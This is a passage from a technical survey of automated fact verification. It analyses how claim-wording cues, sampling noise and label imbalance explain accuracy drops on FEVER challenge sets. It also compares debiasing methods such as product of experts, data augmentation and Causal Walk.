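The symmetric set is the easiest to interpret because it differs least from FEVER. Label proportions explain almost none of BERT's drop on it, since half of the FEVER claims in the comparison and 53% of the new pairs are labeled SUPPORTS. The remaining possible explanations are the cues and the rewritten sentences.

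### A model with two kinds of answer

Suppose a verifier follows the cue in the claim for a share $s$ of its answers, and follows the evidence for the rest with accuracy $a$. If $s$ and $a$ are the same on both tests, then

$$0.862 = 0.791\,s + (1-s)\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.583 = 0.403\,s + (1-s)\,a.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.279 = 0.388\,s$, so $s \approx 0.72$. Putting this back into either equation gives an accuracy of $a \approx 1.04$. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so under these assumptions the cue alone can't cause the whole drop.

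To find out how much it could cause, we can choose a possible value of $a$, use the FEVER score to work out $s$, and predict the score on the new pairs:

| Accuracy when following the evidence ($a$) | Share following the cue ($s$) | Predicted score on new pairs | Drop due to the cue | Drop left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.66 | 60.6% | 25.6 | 2.3 |
| 94% | 0.52 | 65.9% | 20.3 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 72.7% | 13.5 | 14.4 |
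| 86.2% | 0 | 86.2% | 0 | 27.9 |

People agreed with only 94% of the symmetric set's labels, so it is implausible that a model would use the evidence perfectly. If it used the evidence with 94% accuracy, the cue would explain about three quarters of the drop. With perfect use, the cue would explain all but 2.3 points, which could be sampling error.

At least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The one most likely to be wrong is that BERT follows strong and weak cues equally often, because relying on "did not" improves training accuracy more than relying on a phrase that barely predicts the label. If the cue is right for 90% of the FEVER claims where BERT follows it, it would be right 36.7% of the time on the new pairs, which gives $s \approx 0.52$ and $a \approx 82\%$. Both values are believable, and under this assumption the cue explains the whole drop.

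The selection of the original pairs also matters, because Schuster and colleagues drew them from pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, and NSMN probably did better where the cue was right. The cue's accuracy on the originals could therefore be higher than 79.1%, though no more than about 97% (79.1 divided by NSMN's 81.8). At 97%, the cue would score 34.4% on the new pairs, and $a$ would be 98%. Allowing for selection can therefore remove the impossible result, but it still leaves $a$ unrealistically high.

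BERT may also use rewritten evidence less accurately than ordinary Wikipedia sentences. If $a$ is 94% on FEVER, a fall to 78% on the new pairs would explain the remaining 7.6 points. With only two scores, we can't distinguish this explanation from a heavier reliance on strong cues.

The cue explanation closely fits the results of a much weaker model, TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (*Learning from Others' Mistakes*, 2020) trained it on the same claims and evidence as BERT, and it scored 69.4% on FEVER and 43.1% on the symmetric test. If both scores cover only SUPPORTS and REFUTES, a classifier that ignored the evidence and scored 69.4% on FEVER should get $(2 - 0.694)/3 = 43.5\%$ on the new pairs. TinyBERT therefore scored almost exactly what a claim-only classifier would, even though it had the evidence.

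### How much is noise?

A score $A$ on $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. For BERT this is 0.3 points on the roughly 13,300 SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims in FEVER's development set, and 1.8 points on the 717 new pairs. The new pairs come in groups of three that share sentences, so they aren't independent. If BERT always got all three pairs in a group right or all three wrong, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

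On the 200 PolitiHop test claims of Ostrowski and colleagues (149 false, 30 half-true and 21 true), the standard error is about 3 points.

Accuracy also varies between training runs, because the same model trained with a different random seed gives slightly different answers. Over six runs, Sanh and colleagues measured 85.6% for BERT on FEVER (standard deviation 0.3) and 55.1% on the symmetric test (standard deviation 1.5). *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) reports a similar contrast over three runs, with a variation of 0.13 points on FEVER's development set and 0.79 on a set designed to test for cues in the evidence. Runs that score about the same on FEVER can therefore differ noticeably on a challenge set.

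Averaging over seeds reduces this variation, but not the sampling error from having only 717 test pairs. For two models tested on the same symmetric set, the sampling error of the difference in their accuracy can be as large as 2.6 points. It is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same pairs.

The table applies these figures to some published differences, including results from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019). The paper tests two methods, product of experts and debiased focal loss, for making a verifier learn less from claims that a claim-only model already labels correctly.

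| Comparison | Difference in points | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on FEVER and on the new pairs | 27.9 | Yes, easily |
| BERT and NSMN on the new pairs | 0.4 | No |
| BERT and ESIM on the new pairs | 2.4 | No |
| Product of experts and ordinary BERT (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 9.8 | Probably, but the size is uncertain |
| Product of experts and ordinary BERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 4.8 | Across seeds, yes; on new test pairs, unclear |
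| Product of experts and debiased focal loss | 2.2 | No |
| Causal Walk and BERT-Concat on PolitiHop | 4.0 | No |

The choice of baseline can also create a difference. Ordinary BERT scored 58.3% in tests by Schuster and colleagues, 56.5% in tests by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and 55.1% in tests by Sanh and colleagues. That 3.2-point spread is about as large as the 3.3 points that Schuster and colleagues gained by giving some training claims more weight.

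Some differences between laboratories are too large for random seeds to explain. On the second version of the symmetric set, Thorne and Vlachos reported an average accuracy of 74.8% over five BERT runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4, while Utama and colleagues reported 64.4%. The training set-ups must have differed in a way that affects accuracy, perhaps in the evidence for NEI claims or in the input format. This 10-point gap between two ordinary BERT models is larger than most improvements reported on this test.

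### Do tests on other data reveal shortcuts?

Researchers often test a model on a dataset from another source and treat a low score as a sign of shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for question answering. They used five popular models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and others they trained themselves.

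They ranked these models by accuracy on each of five other datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer that lies close to the question's words in the passage. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's own validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, then calculated how much accuracy fell from one group to the other.

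The agreement between the rankings depended heavily on the dataset. Štefánik and colleagues measured it with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, 0.75 for NewsQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Ranking models by accuracy on SQuAD itself gave a $\tau$ of 0.70, so testing on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions was less informative about shortcuts than testing on SQuAD. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could be one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

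Datasets share shortcuts, so a model can do well on one dataset because of a shortcut it learned from another. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA or SearchQA, its accuracy fell by 15% to 16% where the shortcuts didn't apply, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD.

The high correlations also need some caution, because a generally better model tends to score higher everywhere and lose less on hard questions. The two rankings could therefore agree even if the test doesn't detect shortcuts specifically. The study also covers only question answering, so its correlations can't be assumed to hold for FEVER. But it does undermine the assumption that any difficult new dataset will rank verifiers by how much they rely on cues.

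### When the label proportions change

A change in the mix of labels can greatly lower accuracy without any change in what a model has learned. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) studied this using real news articles from Reuters and fake ones from unreliable websites. The classifiers see only the article, not evidence, so this isn't fact verification in FEVER's sense.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an F1 score of 0.991 for the label "fake" on a random test split. When Verma trained it on some topics and tested it on others, F1 fell to 0.807. But the share of fake articles in the test set also fell, from 46% to 12%. With a smaller share of fake articles, the same false alarm rate produces more false alarms per fake article found, which lowers F1.

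To separate the two effects, Verma resampled the real articles until the test again had 46% fakes. F1 rose to 0.943. The change in label proportions therefore caused about 14 of the 18 lost points, and about 5 remained.

Verma also reports a 5.2-point drop in *average precision*, which measures how well the classifier ranks fake articles above real ones without needing a cutoff. This drop probably overstates the loss of ranking ability, although Verma attributes all of it to worse ranking. Average precision also depends on the share of articles that are fake (a random ranking scores that share). The probability that a random fake article ranks above a random real one doesn't depend on that share, and it fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987.

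Whether accuracy drops also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, the resampled F1 didn't fall, because each publisher's style stayed the same and the shortcut still worked.

A larger model made the problem worse. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, averaged an F1 of 0.999 on the random split and 0.26 on new topics over five seeds. Its score on validation articles from the training topics was nearly perfect every time, so it didn't reveal the poor performance on new topics. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, none of the classifiers Verma tried was more accurate than always answering "real".

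Imbalanced labels can also hide differences between models, as they did on PolitiHop. Ostrowski and colleagues tested a simple word-based classifier and two differently trained BERT models, and all three had an accuracy of 76.0%. Their *macro-F1* scores, which average the F1 of each label so that rare labels count equally, were 34.0%, 44.8% and 57.0%.

### Fact-checking systems on four benchmarks

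Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared fact-checking models on SciFact, AVeriTeC, ClimateFEVER and ClimateCheck. They left out FEVER because of its size. AVeriTeC pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web, ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts.

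The table gives macro-F1 for random guessing, for a claim-only classifier based on word frequencies, and for SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC:

| Dataset | Random | Claim only | SANCTUARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 33.2% | 39.6% | 70.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 23.3% | 37.1% | 48.2% |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8% | 36.8% | 38.9% |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8% | 59.5% | 31.4% |

SANCTUARY scores almost 39 points lower on ClimateCheck than on SciFact, while the claim-only classifier scores 20 points higher. ClimateCheck's claims evidently reveal a lot about their labels. These results don't show that SANCTUARY used a shortcut to do well on SciFact, because the claim-only classifier was able to learn ClimateCheck's cues from its training set and SANCTUARY was built for other kinds of claim.

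Usmanova and colleagues mainly blame retrieval. When they gave two Llama 3.1 language models gold evidence in place of retrieved evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. On ClimateCheck, though, this can't be the whole explanation. Retrieved evidence had lowered the accuracy of these models by 24 and 19 points compared with the claim alone, and gold evidence restored only 14 and 15. (The two experiments may have used different search methods, so the figures might not match exactly.)

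A smaller experiment kept both the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the prompt fixed:

| Evidence given | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the 49-point gap between retrieved and gold evidence is far larger than sampling error could produce. But gold evidence raised the score only 6.3 points (four claims) above the score without evidence, and on ClimateCheck it raised the score by one claim.

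Usmanova and colleagues conclude that poor retrieval misleads the model, but some of the drop may instead come from good verification. If a search returns nothing useful, a verifier that judges by the evidence should answer "not enough information" (NEI), which is scored as an error if the gold evidence settles the claim. A model that ignored the evidence would then have had a smaller drop. Consistent with this, Usmanova and colleagues report that language models answered NEI too often on the scientific and informal datasets.

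They also suggest treating differences below about 5 points as noise, because many apparent errors are debatable. Two language models reviewed a sample of 40 errors, and both classified 38% as the result of wrong or ambiguous labels. The warning is sensible for comparisons between datasets, whose labels may differ in quality, but a fixed threshold is less convincing for comparing two models on the same test, because both are scored against the same faulty labels.

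### Controls that separate the causes

The basic control for full pipelines is to repeat the test with gold evidence, as Usmanova and colleagues recommend. They also recommend simple baselines and a separate F1 score for each label. If the label mix has changed, resampling as Verma did shows how much of the drop remains.

As a separate control for rewritten evidence, annotators could rewrite the evidence in the same style without changing the facts, so that the correct label stays the same. Any drop in accuracy on those examples would measure the effect of unfamiliar text.

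Another control is to train the verifier briefly on a few examples from the challenge set. Thorne and Vlachos did this with about 700 symmetric pairs, and BERT's accuracy on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%. BERT could therefore do the task, and its earlier errors came from what it had learned. But the extra training could have taught it to ignore the cues, to handle unusual evidence, or both. This training also lowered accuracy on FEVER from 86.9% to 78.8%, partly because the symmetric pairs contain no NEI examples.

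The most direct control for claim wording needs no new data. A claim-only classifier can split the new symmetric pairs into those where the cue points to the right label and those where it points to the wrong one. In the two-part model, a verifier's accuracy is $s + (1-s)a$ on the first group and $(1-s)a$ on the second, so the difference is $s$. If strange evidence were the only problem, accuracy would fall by a similar amount in both groups and the difference would be close to zero. Splitting FEVER's development set the same way would show whether the verifier relies on the cue equally often there.

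## Which training methods reduce reliance on claim wording, and at what cost?

An ordinary verifier learns give-away phrases because using them lowers its training loss. Researchers have tried changing the loss so that these phrases help less, adding training examples that break the pattern, and correcting the verifier's outputs after training. Most measure success on the symmetric test set and report any fall in FEVER accuracy as the trade-off.

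Some of that fall doesn't mean the verifier has become worse at checking evidence. The cues point to the right answer for most FEVER claims, so a verifier that stops following them loses correct answers it had reached without checking evidence. But a verifier that used the evidence well in place of the cues would lose no accuracy, so a large fall still suggests that the verifier uses the evidence poorly.

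### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Schuster and colleagues kept FEVER's training claims but gave claim $i$ a weight of $1+\alpha_i$, with $\alpha_i$ positive. For each phrase $w_j$ and label $c$, they defined the phrase's bias as the weighted share of its claims that have that label:

$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i:\, w_j \in \text{claim } i,\; y_i = c} (1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\, w_j \in \text{claim } i} (1+\alpha_i)}$$

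They then chose the weights that minimise

$$\sum_j \max_c\, b_j^c + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2 .$$

With three labels, the first term is smallest when every phrase has a share of one third under each label. The second term keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then multiplies each claim's loss by its weight but otherwise proceeds as usual.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 100 claims, of which 83 are labelled REFUTES, 10 SUPPORTS and 7 NEI. The phrase becomes uninformative if each SUPPORTS claim gets a weight of 8.3 and each NEI claim a weight of about 11.9, since every label then has a total weight of 83. However, 17 claims now carry two thirds of the weight, and the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, falls from 100 to about 35.

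Balancing phrases across labels is harder in practice because each claim contains many phrases but has only one weight. Reweighting still cut the share of "did not" occurrences labelled REFUTES from 0.83 to 0.35, and that of "failed to" from 0.88 to 0.33. BERT's accuracy on the new symmetric pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its FEVER accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained about as much on the symmetric pairs (55.9% to 59.3%) but lost more on FEVER (80.8% to 76.0%).

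Even when each phrase is balanced across the labels, two phrases that occur together could still predict the label, and a neural network can learn such combinations.

### Training alongside a claim-only classifier

A claim-only classifier can pick up combinations that a list of phrases would miss. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore trained one together with the main verifier and discarded it at the end. In their *product of experts*, the two models' probabilities for each label are multiplied and rescaled to sum to 1:

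$$p_C(y) = \frac{p_B(y \mid c)\; p_M(y \mid c,e)}{\sum_k p_B(k \mid c)\; p_M(k \mid c,e)}$$

Here $p_B$ comes from the claim-only classifier and $p_M$ from the main verifier. The main verifier's loss is $-\log p_C(y)$ for the correct label $y$. The claim-only classifier learns from its own loss, which does not update any parts the two models share.

The effect shows in the gradient, which determines how far each example moves the verifier. The gradient with respect to the main verifier's score for the correct label, before conversion to a probability, has size $1 - p_C(y)$, compared with $1 - p_M(y)$ in ordinary training.

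Take claims containing "did not", for which the claim-only classifier gives REFUTES 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. The table compares the gradients for a verifier that has learned nothing yet and for one that already gives the correct label 0.8 and the others 0.1 each:

| Correct label | Claim-only probability | Main verifier's probability | Combined probability | Gradient, ordinary | Gradient, product of experts |
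|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| REFUTES | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SUPPORTS | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| SUPPORTS | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

At the start of training, a claim that follows the cue has less than a third of its usual influence, and a claim that breaks it has more than usual. The gap widens as the verifier improves. The gradient is zero only if the combined probability reaches 1, and it is unchanged if the claim-only classifier gives every label equal probability.

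The formula also explains why accuracy on FEVER can fall. The combined loss is lowest when $p_C$ equals the true probability of the label given claim and evidence. For a sufficiently flexible verifier, that means

$$p_M(y \mid c,e) \;\propto\; \frac{p(y \mid c,e)}{p_B(y \mid c)} .$$

Suppose the evidence is hard to interpret, and such claims in FEVER are labelled REFUTES 60% of the time, SUPPORTS 30% and NEI 10%. Dividing by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.75, 3 and 1, so the verifier on its own would assign SUPPORTS a probability of 63%. It would be wrong more often than a verifier that kept the cue.

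Utama and colleagues found a result consistent with this in natural language inference. Putting the biased model back after training restored accuracy on the ordinary test, but performance on HANS, a test in which shared words often suggest the wrong label, fell back to its original poor level. They attribute the lost accuracy on the ordinary test to the verifier getting little training signal from the down-weighted examples, which in effect shrinks the training set.

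*Debiased focal loss*, also by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, uses the claim-only probability as a direct weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\bigl(1 - p_B(y \mid c)\bigr)^{\gamma} \log p_M(y \mid c,e)$$

With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 2$, a "did not" claim labelled REFUTES gets a weight of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and one labelled SUPPORTS gets $0.9^2 = 0.81$, about 20 times as much. Unlike in the product of experts, the weight does not depend on what the main verifier has learned.

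Product of experts raised BERT's score on the symmetric test set from 56.5% to 66.3%, and debiased focal loss raised it to 64.0%. Debiased focal loss lowered the FEVER score by 2.9 points, from 86.0% to 83.1%. The effect of product of experts on the FEVER score is less clear because two figures have been published for the same experiment. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.46%, a small gain, but Sanh and colleagues quote it as 84.46%, a loss of 1.5 points, presumably because of a typo in one of the papers. Later experiments by other teams found losses of between 0.3 and 2.5 points, so a loss is more likely than a gain.

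More direct evidence that these methods reduce reliance on the claim comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who correlated each verifier's loss on individual examples with the claim-only classifier's loss. The correlation was lower after either kind of training, so the two models' errors had become less alike. Product-of-experts training is still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

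### Lowering confidence

Utama and colleagues wanted the verifier to keep learning from claims that follow the cue, but to be less sure of them. Their *confidence regularisation* begins with a "teacher", a BERT verifier trained in the ordinary way. A claim-only classifier then supplies $\beta$, the probability it gives to the claim's correct label. If $t_y$ is the teacher's probability for label $y$, the softened probability is

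$$\tilde{t}_y = \frac{t_y^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

A second BERT verifier learns to reproduce these softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

If the teacher gives REFUTES 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, and $\beta = 0.8$, the target for REFUTES falls to 0.47 and the others rise to 0.26 each. With $\beta = 0.1$, REFUTES falls only to 0.87. The labels keep their order unless $\beta$ is exactly 1, so the verifier learns the right answer even from claims that follow the cue. That probably explains why FEVER accuracy did not fall; it rose slightly, from 85.8% to 86.4%. The score on version 1 of the symmetric set rose from 57.9% to 60.5%.

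Some of the improvement may come from learning from a teacher's probabilities, which is known to help in general, rather than from reduced reliance on cues. On HANS, doing this without softening raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, while the full method reached 69.1%. Utama and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on FEVER.

The method also needs enough training examples that the cue alone does not label correctly. In one dataset of question pairs, shared words alone gave the right label for almost 80% of examples, and many softened targets were close to uniform. On test pairs designed to defeat that cue, the method raised accuracy only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on the other test pairs from 96.9% to 71.0%.

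### When nobody has identified the cue

All these methods require someone to know that the claim's wording is the problem. Sanh and colleagues replaced the claim-only classifier with a *weak learner*, a model too small to do the task well. They used TinyBERT, trained on claims and evidence in the ordinary way, and assumed it would learn mostly the easy cues, whatever those were.

To check this, they examined 1,000 inference examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 46% of them it predicted a contradiction, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 51% it predicted that the hypothesis followed, mostly when the two sentences shared many words. Researchers had already identified both cues, negation and word overlap, by hand.

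TinyBERT was then frozen, and its scores were added to BERT's during training. This is product of experts again, because adding scores before converting them to probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. A second version adds 0.3 times the ordinary loss. In the second row of the gradient table, that would raise the gradient from 0.03 to $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.09$, so the verifier still learns something from examples that the weak learner finds easy.

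Averaged over six runs, the first version raised the symmetric score from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered the FEVER score from 85.6% to 82.0%. The second version raised the symmetric score less, to 57.9%, and lowered the FEVER score only slightly, to 85.3%.

Training with a weak learner can backfire if that learner is too strong. When a 41-million-parameter model replaced the 4-million-parameter TinyBERT as the weak learner, BERT scored 97% on the HANS examples where shared words mislead, but 3% on those where they point to the right answer. On ordinary inference examples it scored 28%, below chance. BERT still relied on the cue, but had learned to predict the opposite of what it suggested.

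### Adding examples that break the pattern

Another approach is to change the training data, much as VitaminC does with Wikipedia edits. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, generated contrasting pairs automatically. From a claim and its evidence, a language model writes a negative version of the claim. A word search then finds the corresponding words in the evidence and replaces them. For a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, the result might be:

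| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Roth is an English actor | original ("English") | SUPPORTS |
| Roth is an American actor | original ("English") | REFUTES |
| Roth is an English actor | changed ("American") | REFUTES |
| Roth is an American actor | changed ("American") | SUPPORTS |

Suppose a phrase occurs in 90 SUPPORTS claims and 10 REFUTES claims. If every SUPPORTS claim appears again with evidence changed to refute it, the phrase occurs 90 times under SUPPORTS and 100 times under REFUTES, and the share of its occurrences labeled SUPPORTS falls from 0.90 to 0.47.

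In the results that Lee and colleagues published with CrossAug's code, the method raised performance on the symmetric set from 59.1% to 68.2% and lowered it on FEVER from 86.4% to 85.1%. CrossAug also beat the baseline on the symmetric set when they used only 1% of FEVER's training data. But CrossAug's four pairs have exactly the structure of a group in the symmetric set, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with the format.

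Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, generated new examples without specifying a format or a cue. They trained a GPT-2 classifier on just 500 FEVER examples, on the assumption that it would learn mainly superficial patterns. The probability $p(y \mid x)$ that it gave to an example's correct label served as a measure of bias. They sorted all examples into five equal groups by this measure and trained a second GPT-2 model to write an example $x$ from its label $y$ and its group $b$, by minimising

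$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\sum_i \log p\bigl(x^{(i)} \mid b^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\bigr).$$

An example might fall into the most biased group if the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.98, and into the least biased group if that probability is 0.15. After training, Wang and colleagues requested new examples from the less biased groups, removed unreliable ones, added the rest to the pool and repeated the process five times. This expanded FEVER's training set from 243,000 to 607,000 examples.

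BERT trained on the enlarged set scored 70.0% on version 1 of the symmetric set, up from 56.5%, and 72.6% on version 2, up from 63.8%. Its FEVER accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 89.6%. The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain these gains. In a corresponding natural language inference experiment, the full method raised accuracy on HANS from 61.2% to 71.7%, but generating examples without the group markers raised it only to 63.1%.

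A small number of handwritten examples can also have a large effect. The brief extra training that Thorne and Vlachos gave their verifiers, on pairs from version 2 of the symmetric set, tends to overwrite what a verifier learned from FEVER. They therefore added a penalty called *elastic weight consolidation*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

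Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ after training on FEVER, and $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the FEVER predictions are to it. $\lambda$ was set to 10 million. Changing a parameter by 0.001 would add a penalty of 0.005 if $F_i = 10^{-3}$, but 0.000005 if $F_i = 10^{-6}$. The extra training therefore mostly changes parameters that have little effect on FEVER predictions.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
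|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| Symmetric pairs mixed into FEVER | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| FEVER, then symmetric pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, with the penalty | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

The penalty recovered about 40% of the lost FEVER accuracy but lowered accuracy on the symmetric pairs by 1 to 2 points. Thorne and Vlachos describe the gains from mixing the data as modest, which is accurate for BERT. For RoBERTa, mixing gained 8.7 points, compared with 12.7 from separate training, without lowering FEVER accuracy. These scores are not comparable with those of the other methods, because only these verifiers had trained on symmetric pairs written by the same people who wrote the test pairs.

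### Subtracting the claim at test time

CLEVER (2023) leaves the training data alone. As Liu and colleagues describe it, CLEVER trains a claim-only model and a separate model for claim and evidence, and subtracts the first model's output from the second's. In its simplest form, the score for label $y$ is

$$s(y) = f_{\text{claim + evidence}}(y) - f_{\text{claim}}(y).$$

Suppose the full model scores REFUTES at 2.0 and SUPPORTS at 1.4, and the claim-only model scores them at 1.5 and 0.3. Subtracting the claim-only scores leaves 0.5 for REFUTES and 1.1 for SUPPORTS, so the answer changes to SUPPORTS.

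If the outputs are log probabilities, this subtraction corresponds to the ratio $p(y \mid c,e)/p(y \mid c)$ that product of experts is meant to learn, but it is computed after training. As with product of experts, when the evidence is hard to interpret, the correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one because the claim's wording is strongly associated with its correct label.

Liu and colleagues report that CLEVER beat CrossAug and versions of product of experts by at least 5.85 points on "unbiased claims". Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage on Adversarial FEVER, where CLEVER beat ordinary BERT by 0.8 points, or about six claims. On ordinary FEVER claims, CLEVER scored 3.5 points lower than BERT.

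### Front-door adjustment in Causal Walk

Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods handle simple cues, like negation, but not cues spread over several pieces of evidence. Their method, Causal Walk, uses a technique from causal inference meant for cases where the source of the bias can't be observed.

Zhang and colleagues start with a causal graph in which $G$ is the input (the claim and its evidence), $L$ is the label, and $U$ is everything unobserved that influences both, such as an annotator's habit of using "not" when writing a false claim. An ordinary verifier estimates $P(L \mid G)$, which includes the association created by $U$. Zhang and colleagues aim to estimate $P(L \mid do(G))$ instead, the distribution of the label if someone set the input directly, which would remove $U$'s influence on the input.

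If $U$ were known, one could hold it constant. Since it isn't, they introduce a *mediator* $R$, something through which the whole effect of $G$ on $L$ passes. Their mediator is the reasoning path, a sequence of sentences that starts with the claim and moves through the evidence. If $U$ has no influence on the path except through the input, the *front-door adjustment* gives

$$P(L \mid do(G=g)) = \sum_r P(r \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(L \mid r, g')\, P(g').$$

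The inner sum takes a path found in one input and averages its effect over all inputs $g'$, weighted by how common they are. This is meant to remove whatever that input contributes apart from the path.

In an example with invented numbers, 20% of inputs contain "did not". A path leads to either a contradiction or confirmation.

| Path | REFUTES, with "did not" | REFUTES, without | Average over all inputs |
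|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a contradiction | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Finds confirmation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the contradiction path and 0.4 to the confirmation path for one claim with "did not". The ordinary estimate for REFUTES is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.69$, and the adjusted estimate is $0.6 \times 0.87 + 0.4 \times 0.14 \approx 0.58$.

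Causal Walk has to estimate two terms, one of which is the probability of a path, $P(r \mid g)$. BERT turns the claim and each evidence sentence into a vector, and a network calculates the probability of moving from any sentence to any other. The model multiplies the probabilities of the steps in each path and keeps the three most probable paths.

Causal Walk can't average over every possible input to compute the effect of a path (the inner sum), so it groups the training inputs under each label into five clusters and uses the cluster centres instead. It weights the centres by their similarity to the path, multiplies the result by 0.1, and adds it to the path's own score. It also averages the scores before converting them to probabilities, which only approximates averaging the probabilities.

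### Does the adjustment do what the theory promises?

In their ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed the adjustment and kept the paths. In a separate test they kept the adjustment but used FEVER's annotations to train the model to walk through the gold evidence:

| Version | FEVER | FEVER-MH | Adversarial FEVER | Adversarial FEVER-MH | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Causal Walk | 90.19% | 92.88% | 62.13% | 67.08% | 80.00% |
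| No adjustment | 87.86% | 90.69% | 60.86% | 65.35% | 77.00% |
| Paths trained on gold evidence | 89.48% | 91.87% | 59.72% | 64.36% | 78.00% |

The adjustment helped everywhere, but it added 2.3 points on FEVER, where the cues are useful, and 1.3 points, or about ten claims, on Adversarial FEVER. This isn't the pattern one would expect from removing a shortcut, and a general improvement to the classifier would produce the same result.

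In the second test, training the model to visit the right sentences lowered every score, most of all on the adversarial claims, which casts some doubt on the idea that the path represents reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training made the model commit too firmly to a few steps, so that one early mistake ruined the path. Another possibility is that the paths were useful for some reason other than leading to the evidence.

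The assumption that $U$ affects the path only through the input is hard to defend. Causal Walk learns its steps partly from the correct labels, so any sentence that predicts a label can become a likely stop on the path. A clear candidate is the stock sentence "The post was flagged as part", which Zhang and colleagues identify as a cue in PolitiHop. Since every path also starts with the claim, a phrase like "did not" is part of the mediator that is supposed to be free of bias.

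Information can also reach the label without being on the path, because the network that processes the path starts from a summary of the claim and all its evidence.

Another problem is that the causal graph Zhang and colleagues draw fits neither possible meaning of $L$. If $L$ is the label in FEVER, the model's paths cannot have caused it, because annotators chose it years before Causal Walk computed any path. If $L$ is the label the model outputs, a path can affect it, but annotators' habits influence it only through the training data and the input, which is not what the graph shows. The front-door formula may still be a useful way to design a network, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting verifier is free of bias.

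### MuPlon

*MuPlon* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2025) adds a second adjustment to this design. This adjustment is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant evidence sentences before the model chooses a path. MuPlon then estimates the bias of the training data from cluster centres, as Causal Walk does, and subtracts it from the final scores.

| Version | FEVER | FEVER-MH | Adversarial FEVER | Adversarial FEVER-MH |
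|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MuPlon | 91.9% | 93.3% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Without the evidence adjustment | 88.7% | 90.7% | 61.1% | 65.3% |
| Without the front-door part | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.3% | 64.4% |

MuPlon beats Causal Walk by 1.7 points on FEVER, 2.5 on Adversarial FEVER, and half a point on PolitiHop, which is one claim. MuPlon's ablation looks better than Causal Walk's, because the front-door part contributed about twice as much on the adversarial claims (4.3 points) as on FEVER (2.1).

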